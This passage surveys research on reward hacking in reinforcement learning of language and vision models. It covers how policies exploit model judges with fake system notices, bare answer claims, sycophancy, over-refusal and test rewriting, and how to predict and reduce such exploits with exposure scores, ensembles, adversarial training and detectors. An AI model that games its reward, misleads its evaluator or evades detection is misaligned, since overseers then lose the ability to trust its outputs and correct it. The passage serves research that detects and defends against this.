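In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the policy and the judge over wider ranges, on creative writing. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. This model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs, and they used it as the reference measure. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts.

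There were two kinds of judges. Answer-only judges wrote just their choice and were trained on examples of the right choice. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for ending with the right choice.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with an online form of DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and the judge chose between them. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where its two choices cancelled out. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

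The researchers saved stories from the policy every ten steps and later compared saved versions with each other. They converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The table averages the five highest reference ratings from each run.

| Policy | Judge | Reference rating with answer-only judge | Reference rating with reasoning judge |
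|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | – |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With answer-only judges, quality kept rising after the judge became larger than the policy. Replacing the 4B judge with the 14B one produced a 163-point gain, which means the reference model would prefer the better policy's stories about 72% of the time. Reasoning judges also improved with size overall, but the 14B one did slightly worse than the 8B one.

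Larger policies also did better under a 4B answer-only judge. The 8B policy peaked at step 450 and was still close to its best at the end. It had twice as many parameters as the judge, so this run should have gone badly if exploitation grew whenever a policy outgrew its judge.

With the 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their highest reference ratings near the end of training, but the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy improved faster than the others and had the highest peak of the four, but it also started to decline sooner.

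The 4B policy is a clear case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge it trained against rose from 1808 to 1972, while its reference rating fell from 803 to 502. (The researchers calculated these ratings separately from those in the table, so the two sets aren't comparable.) The 301-point fall means the reference model would prefer the later stories to the earlier ones only about 15% of the time. The ratings are noisy, but the fall is much larger than the 128-point jump that one rating made in ten steps of a related run.

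Reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often than answer-only judges did on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained against answer-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, that advantage was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, losing 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained against answer-only judges.

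But the two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the training method could be responsible instead of the reasoning. Training the same reasoning judge for longer could also make it less useful. A version with 79.2% accuracy on fixed pairs produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

Wang cites a partly contrary result from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which Liu and colleagues reportedly found that policies easily exploited judges that didn't reason. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a stronger reference judge, but partly by producing text that misled it, which would make reasoning judges look safer than they were.

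Raychev and colleagues also varied how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its starting point. Under an answer-only judge, weakening this constraint by a factor of 50 raised the highest reference rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Moving further from the starting policy improved quality over the range they tested. This fits Gao and colleagues' curves if quality had not yet peaked. These runs lasted only 260 steps, so quality could have declined later.

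The study's main weakness is its reference model, an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the policies and the smaller judges. The smaller judges also learned from its verdicts, so it may share the answer-only judges' errors and favor their policies. A much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, barely more than half.

Some of the rise in quality may be exploitation that the reference model can't detect. The reference model compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts. At the peak of the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Each combination also had only one training run, so the early peak of the 8B policy could be partly luck.

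### Larger vision-language policies hacked less

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that larger policies did better when the reward stayed the same. The policies, Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, answered questions about images. In the main task, they had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones.

Most of the rewards were rules, not model judges. The simplest scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals, so a policy could score well by refusing harmless questions. A better version also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a check for keywords describing the image. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, later labeled which answers were reward hacking. The table shows the share of answers with that label.

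| Reward | 2B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy | 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus keywords from the answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus keywords about the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under all three rewards. This doesn't quite measure how much training increased exploitation, because larger models may have made fewer such mistakes before training. But hacked answers were especially common among those that earned more reward than the answers of a model trained only on examples, which suggests that the reward encouraged them.

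The 32B policy was also far from safe. Under the simplest reward, 54.9% of its answers were worse than those of the model trained only on examples. The hacking rate was lower, at 18.3%, because an answer can get worse without counting as hacking. Adding keywords from the reference answer to the reward lowered the share of worse answers to 26.4% and made the average answer better than before.

Yao and colleagues conclude that checking visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. Adding image keywords to the reward raised hacking at every policy size, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2B policy. When a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, the second test used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the method of checking. The model that checked the evidence during training also measured hacking afterward,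 so a policy that learned to mislead it would have received a higher reward and a lower measured hacking rate.

The effect of policy size also depended on the training algorithm, even with the task and reward held constant. The researchers created an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted a point for anything else. With GRPO, hacking rates stayed between 48% and 53% as the policy grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, a similar method that compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by their spread, the rates were 67–68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5%.

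### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues measured the best quality available from each judge's selections rather than exploitation during training.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect of more strength or capacity | Reference measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Size of the agent | Flawed reward formula | True reward fell in 5 of 9 cases | Formula for the true goal |
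| Gao and colleagues | Policy, 1.2B or 6B | Reward model | Little difference in overoptimization | 6B reward model |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 3M to 3B | 1.2B policy | Less overoptimization | 6B reward model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Policy and its implied reward, 1B to 6.9B | Human preference data | Less overoptimization | GPT-4's preferences |
| Aouad and colleagues | Judge's data, 600 to 300,000 comparisons | 4B model that wrote the answers | Higher peak quality | 70B reward model |
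| Wang | Policy, 0.5B or 1.5B | Judge | Small, mixed effect | Correct answers |
| Wang | Judge, 1.5B to 7B | Policy | Less exploitation | Correct answers |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, 0.6B to 8B | 4B judge | Higher peaks, but earlier decline with reasoning judges | 32B judge |
| Raychev and colleagues | Judge, 0.6B to 14B | 4B policy | Better stories, with an exception among reasoning judges | 32B judge |
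| Yao and colleagues | Policy, 2B to 32B | Reward, mostly rules | Lower hacking rate | 235B vision-language model |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how much skill the exploits require. Small networks didn't find the strategy of stopping one car to speed up all the others. Refusing a question or making an arithmetic mistake takes no special ability, so a small policy can do either as well as a large one.

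A more capable policy can also earn more of its reward by completing the task. In the earlier drawer example, where the robot started with 10% successes, wrong-object failures rose from 10% to 30% at β = 0.2. If the robot instead starts with 40% successes, they rise only to 12%. The rise is smaller with the same judge because training also reinforces successes, and there are now many more of them.

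This protection depends on the judge scoring successes higher than wrong-object failures. If those two scores are swapped, even the better robot ends up with about 97% wrong-object failures at β = 0.02, and its greater starting ability only delays the problem. A larger policy could therefore exploit a judge less in one study and more in another, depending on how the judge ranks good work against the policy's most common mistakes.

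The studies also measure training progress differently. Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy declined after fewer steps than their 4B policy, while Gao and colleagues' policies peaked at about the same KL divergence. These results could be compatible if larger models moved further with each step in the story experiment. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less, but they trained it with a different algorithm. The surviving KL records from the story experiment aren't reliable enough to check whether its larger policy moved further.

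The least tested case is a policy that can solve problems its judge can't. Such a judge might be unable to tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one, however carefully it checked the work. Wang cites one experiment of this kind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a weaker judge with fixed weights. Using an even weaker judge reportedly sped up the hacking. This agrees with other evidence that worse judges are easier to exploit, but weakening the judge also widens the gap in ability between it and the policy. Showing that the gap itself matters would require keeping the judge fixed and training several policies, ranging from much less capable than the judge to much more capable.

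## Can exploitation be predicted before training?

Researchers can partly predict exploitation before training. They have sampled the starting policy, checked which of its bad answers the judge accepts, and used the results to correctly identify which of several known exploits the policy would learn first. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is a much weaker predictor, and neither method can anticipate an exploit that nobody has thought to look for.

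### Why an accurate judge can be a bad reward

A fixed test set measures how often a judge is right about outputs that already exist. Training then changes the outputs, favoring whatever the judge scores highest.

In an invented example, half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge scores each correct answer 0.8. It scores wrong answers 0, except for a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the policy's output, which it scores 1. This judge has an AUROC of .998, and a test set of 1,000 answers from the policy has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind. Yet under the tilt formula with β = 0.02, about 98% of the trained policy's answers are of the rare kind and only 2% are correct.

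Regret is the gap between the quality a policy reaches and the best it could have reached. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret after optimization. In the example, the judge's average error is tiny because the starting policy rarely gives the answers the judge overrates, but regret depends on how often the *trained* policy gives them.

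A missing guarantee still leaves room for accuracy to be a useful guide in practice. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models, each trained on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each model took a turn as the reference measure while the other nine served as judges. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of prompts with a better and a worse answer to each. They then optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the judge and calculated

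(quality after optimizing for the judge − starting quality) / (quality after optimizing for the reference − starting quality).

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was .75 for best-of-*n* and .61 for PPO. More accurate judges produced better policies on average, but judges of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different ones. This was also a fairly easy test of accuracy as a predictor, because the judges differed only in random label noise. Judges built from different data also differ in their systematic errors, which a policy can exploit.

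If a judge's errors were the independent, bell-shaped noise that Gao and colleagues analyzed, its accuracy would determine how much of any gain in score is real. Half the gain would be real for a judge that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and about nine-tenths for one that ranks 90% correctly. Some of Wen and colleagues' judges behaved roughly like this. With others of similar accuracy, quality fell as selection became stronger, which independent noise of this kind can't cause.

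### Can a better test set fix this?

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to test the judge on answers from the policy it will train. When Wen and colleagues did this, the correlation fell from .75 to .64 for best-of-*n* and rose only from .61 to .65 for PPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which makes a judge worse on all answers, so testing it on the policy's own answers reveals no particular weakness.

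Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the judge's scores vary across the policy's answers. In the same paper, this variance predicted the rise in reward during training better than accuracy did. If a judge ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy may still learn slowly. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted true quality.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs for a test set. They had 14 public reward models pick the best of up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. For each model, they measured how far the results diverged from those of a reference as the number of answers grew. The table shows how much of the variation in this divergence five of the designs explained for one of the study's two policies.

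| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 21% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |
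| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. Its human-written solutions were much shorter than its wrong answers, so a judge could score well by preferring short answers. Asking the judge to reject many wrong answers from different models leaves fewer such shortcuts.

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't isolate exploitation, because a judge that is merely uninformative also diverges from the reference. They also warn against designing a benchmark only to match this measure. Benchmark designs that explained about 90% of the divergence explained 74% of the variation in results after PPO, while some that tracked the divergence less closely explained over 83%.

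Two other benchmark studies suggest that a single score for the judge is not enough to predict the results of training against it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that a reward model's low-end scores predicted human ratings of the trained policies better than its average score did. The paper's explanation is that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark strongly predicts best-of-*n* results, but that results after reinforcement learning also depend on whether the policy and the reward model share a model lineage.

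Static accuracy is still useful for ruling out very poor judges, and Lee and colleagues found that it predicted success rates well across robot judges. It is less reliable for choosing between good judges. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, for example, a less accurate checkpoint of a judge produced a better policy than a more accurate checkpoint did.

### Exposure

Whether a policy learns an exploit depends on its own habits as well as the judge's errors. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a score called exposure:

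exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Each step in the runs had 256 answers. If a pattern appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step.

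One study examined 14 patterns that contain no real mathematics, such as a lone brace, a fake system notice or a bare claim that the answer is correct. It measured false-positive rates by giving each judge a typical example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. It used exact strings because an example's acceptance rate can differ from its pattern's average by up to 67 percentage points.

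The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. Each judge therefore faced the same pattern at three frequencies, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the policy's habits.

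The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. Four of the judges were used in 24 runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. The original policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Another nine runs used the other three judges, which were held out, on hard problems. The last three were control runs with a policy that had never learned the patterns.

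In all 12 runs where the policy exploited its judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false-positive rate and its propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither, so neither rate alone would have identified it.

The researchers also tested how well each measure separated the patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't, across the 24 runs with the four main judges:

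| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | .974 |
| False-positive rate | .937 |
| Propensity | .847 |
| Static accuracy | .379 |

The false-positive rate predicts exploitation nearly as well as exposure here because many patterns almost never fool a given judge, and both measures rule those out. Exposure is more useful for ranking the patterns that remain. Static accuracy scores below .5 because the policy tended to exploit the more accurate judges, but with only four judges this could easily be chance. Static accuracy also can't distinguish between patterns within a run, since they all share the same judge.

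In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate model it came from. A comparison by Lyu and colleagues, who trained identical starting policies against both, helps explain why. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems. It exploited the original only in the one run where a pattern's exposure was high enough.

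### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. GRPO's group-relative advantage suggests why. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets the advantage

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

An accepted answer gets a smaller advantage when the judge accepts a larger share of answers. Early in training, the judges that proved exploitable accepted about 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

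The exploit also has to earn more than the answers it competes with. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, its advantage is proportional to

(false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 60%, the formula gives 1.0 when *q* is 20% and about −0.1 when *q* is 65%, so training would make the pattern slightly rarer on the easy problems. Multiplying the formula by propensity gives a score with an AUROC of .993, higher than exposure's, although Lyu and colleagues treat this as a secondary analysis.

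Luo and colleagues make the same comparison with competing outputs in their check of a robot's initial rollouts. In drawer experiments that trained only the choice of noise sequence, the margin by which wrong-object failures outscored the average attempt correlated at .80 with the change in those failures during training. The judge's ability to rank successes above those failures correlated with that change at only .10.

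The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in acceptance rates. But the difference was similar in size among problems from a single source.

### Predictions made in advance

Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, which is consistent with the policy needing a fairly constant number of undeserved rewards to learn a pattern. Lyu and colleagues fitted this relationship to the main runs and used it to predict later ones. For an exposure of 3.1, the fit puts the start of exploitation near step 88. The earlier example's exposure of 1.5 is below 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern that the policy exploited in the main runs.

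They then trained six new policies, each on data containing only two patterns, which made up 3–3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. The table lists the pattern with the higher exposure first.

| Judge | Patterns | Exposures | Predicted start (90% window) | First pattern exploited | Later exploitation of the other |
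|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority; unsupported explanation | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | Claim of authority, step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Same | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | Claim of authority, step 50 | Step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Brace; "Thought process:" | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | Brace, step 40 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | Brace, step 40 | Step 170 |
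| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported explanation; fake system notice | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | Unsupported explanation, step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Same | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | Unsupported explanation, step 50 | None |

All six predictions were correct about the first pattern and the window, although exploitation always began earlier than the central estimate. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the last two.

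Four other runs repeated earlier ones, except that answers using one pattern were automatically rejected. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four, but did not correctly predict the false-positive rate in any. In the run where it predicted the wrong exploit, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted of the policy's answers overall, so the policy had little to gain from using that pattern. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy exploited another pattern instead.

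Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by the end of training. For example, the brace spread first because the policy wrote it more often, but the judge accepted it only 69% of the time. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so it became the more rewarding answer once braces filled most groups. The second pattern can take over only if the policy keeps producing it. In one run, the judge accepted the second pattern far more often than the first, but the policy had stopped writing it.

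### Does this work for exploits that nobody planted?

The main weakness of the exposure study is that the researchers had to teach the policy the exploit patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, exposure would have been below 0.03, and the three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. This result agrees with the theory but leaves open how well exposure predicts exploits that develop without being taught.

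Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run suggests that measuring exposure before training could miss some exploits. The initial policy probably rarely gave an opening such as "Thought process:" as its whole answer, so its measured exposure might have been close to zero. A policy could still learn to produce this output gradually if shorter, emptier answers earned slightly more reward at each stage.

The evidence also comes from one small policy and one kind of task. For the three held-out judges, the exposure threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. Some newer judges make few of these particular errors. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other examples. Lyu and colleagues calculated that its highest exposure would be below 0.17 and didn't train a policy against it. A stronger policy might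 find other errors in the same judge.

Even for a known exploit, measuring the starting policy may not predict how soon exploitation becomes common if other parts of training change. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained language models on programming problems where they could cheat by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach a rate of cheating on half its answers. Learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems all affected the timing.

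This is compatible with the exposure results, which compare patterns under nearly identical training settings. More answers per problem also mean more chances to find a rare exploit. Cheating began sooner when easy problems came first than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems are then grouped together later in training, when few correct answers compete with cheats. That fits the difference between hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

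One simulator is designed to predict when cheating will become dominant during training. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch. It learns the update rules from a few real training runs. After ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted this timing for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes, with an average error of 11%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe had an error of 24%.

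The simulator also helped choose problem orders that nearly doubled the time before cheating became dominant. It needs previous runs in which someone has labeled the cheating, so it can forecast when a known exploit will spread but won't discover a new one. The rewards also came from flawed code checks instead of model judges.

### What an auditor should measure

An audit should start with the policy's own answers to the training problems, scored by the judge exactly as they will be during training. An independent check can then identify the false positives, and a person can group them into patterns. This would catch mistakes missing from any published list. For each pattern, the auditor should calculate the propensity, the false-positive rate and the average acceptance rate of competing answers, separately for hard and easy problems.

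The sample must be large enough to catch fairly uncommon behavior. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers for each policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a pattern never appears in a sample of that size, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 in their set-up. Known exploits are worth testing on the judge even if the policy doesn't use them yet, because a high false-positive rate means the judge could reward them if the policy starts using them later in training.

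During training, the auditor should repeat these measurements on the current policy and check a sample of its highest-scoring answers against the reference measure. Even after one exploit has taken over, the judge's acceptance rates for the other patterns show which of them could replace it. These checks have to be frequent. Lyu and colleagues tested their policies every ten steps, and in one run the second exploit came only ten steps after the first.

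## What reduces exploitation, and at what cost?

Most remedies slow or reduce exploitation, and few have removed it. The strongest tests train a policy against the repaired judge, because fixing known mistakes can leave others for the policy to exploit. Most of these tests used language models.

### Penalties and early stopping

The usual first defense is a KL penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against 44-million-parameter reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference measure. They reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented overoptimization but also much of the real improvement.

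Newer models face the same trade-off. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B keeps a correct answer when a user disagrees. Reinforcement learning raised its sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6% and its helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2. With a KL penalty, they rose only to 53.8% and 70.1. The penalty prevented about 41% of the increase in sycophancy but also about 26% of the gain in helpfulness. It can't do much better than this, because it penalizes any move away from the starting policy, whether the new outputs are better or worse.

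Early stopping ends training when a held-out reference measure stops improving, without changing the reward. The timing doesn't have to be exact if quality declines gradually. Under Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for reinforcement learning, a policy that moves 30% past the best stopping point, measured by the square root of its KL divergence, keeps about 96% of its best gain, and one that moves twice as far as that point keeps about 61%.

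It is harder to stop training in time when an exploit appears suddenly. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, sycophancy diverged from the reward only after long training, while summary quality peaked early and then declined. On programming tasks, performance collapsed soon after the policy learned to cheat on the tests. No single stopping point will suit every task in a run that mixes them.

The reference measure also needs to be independent of the judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the judges, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization, so a developer who relied on the reward model might have stopped training too late. Some failures leave no good point at which to stop, as with Luo and colleagues' robot, which opened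 the wrong drawer more often at every checkpoint.

### Approving each step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. A robot could therefore learn to turn a misleading label towards the camera early in an episode because the judge's final score then goes up. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this credit. The usual objective for an action at step *t* is

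*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA replaces this with

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A model judge could supply that estimate.

The agent can still learn the first steps of a long task if the overseer recognizes their value, but it gains nothing from preparing a trick the overseer wouldn't approve of. The paper describes this as giving up some protection against single-step reward hacking, which is easier to deal with, in exchange for more protection against the multi-step kind. The same mechanism also gives the agent no reason to learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

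MONA would probably do little to prevent the exploits in most of the experiments on model judges. If a whole answer counts as one action, writing only "Solution" is a single-step exploit. A judge that ignores which drawer the instruction names would probably also approve of each movement towards the wrong drawer.

### Ensembles, and the errors their members share

An ensemble scores each output with several judges, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores:

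- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

Suppose four judges give an answer 0 and the fifth gives it 5. The mean is 1, the minimum is 0, and with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives −1. If all five judges give the answer 5, every rule gives 5.

With best-of-*n* selection from up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble's minimum score and penalizing variance among its scores both prevented overoptimization. When the preference labels were noisy, ensembles raised the final reference score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. PPO still overoptimized somewhat against the ensembles, but a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented this with no notable loss of quality.

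The drawback is having to train and run five judges. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for a way to estimate uncertainty with less compute.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 answers.

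Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate an answer that one of them had picked, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again with a new seed therefore provides only a weak check on the first one's errors. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

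Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the judges in an ensemble shared. An assistant trained against an ensemble put about half its answers in list form, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the policy to produce outputs very different from the judges' training data, where all the judges extrapolate in the same wrong way.

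Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, they give the same scores they would give if the answer were really that good. A variance penalty doesn't help, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

They also calculate how much correlated errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If the errors of *J* judges have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the judges reduces the error variance as much as averaging

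*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be better, because Afrin and Shihab used another model's score in place of true quality. Random errors in that score look like errors shared by all the judges.

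In a second test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble missed most of the problems it could have gotten right. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. These tests selected answers without training the policy, and a small pilot with training was inconclusive.

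Judges in an ensemble can also make the same mistaken rejections. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when this happens, the policy trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and that combining the judges into a jury doesn't remove the problem.

The two judges in the drawer experiment show how shared errors could affect robots. If Robometer's and RoboReward-8B's scores were averaged, wrong-object failures would have a mean score of .78, compared with about .56 for all attempts, so Luo and colleagues' check would still predict that training makes these failures more common. These averages don't show the effect of using the lower of the two scores instead, because that depends on the scores of individual attempts.

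### Training the judge on answers that fool it

Disagreement between judges may be more useful for finding mistakes than for penalizing them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared two reward models that differed only in random seed. The correlation between the models' disagreement and answer quality was −.05 on ordinary answers and −.70 on answers written to make them disagree.

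Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second policy to attack the judge. An attacking answer earns

judge's score − λ × second reward model's score

as long as the judge rates it above the starting policy's average. λ is around 10, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model rates very poorly. The researchers then retrain the judge from scratch with about 1,000 extra comparisons, each pairing an ordinary good answer with a successful attack and labelling the ordinary one as better.

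The attacks exposed errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human raters preferred the ordinary answer over the attack's answer in 79% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained new policies against the repaired judges. The policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models, but their peak quality was only slightly higher in an experiment that used a larger reward model as the reference measure. The main benefit is therefore a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training, and a developer who could already stop at the right time would gain little. The method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench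 rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a static test would not have shown most of the benefit.

After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker no longer succeeded. The judge may still have had errors that the second model shared, because the attacker can only find errors on which the two disagree. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

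*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies against adversarially trained reward models at two KL penalties. Compared with policies trained on ordinary reward models, these policies tended to stay closer to their starting points, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference.

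### Detecting exploits inside the judge

Beigi and colleagues add a detector called the Auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activations instead of its score. The Auditor learns alongside a policy called the Hacker, which is trained to earn a high score without being detected.

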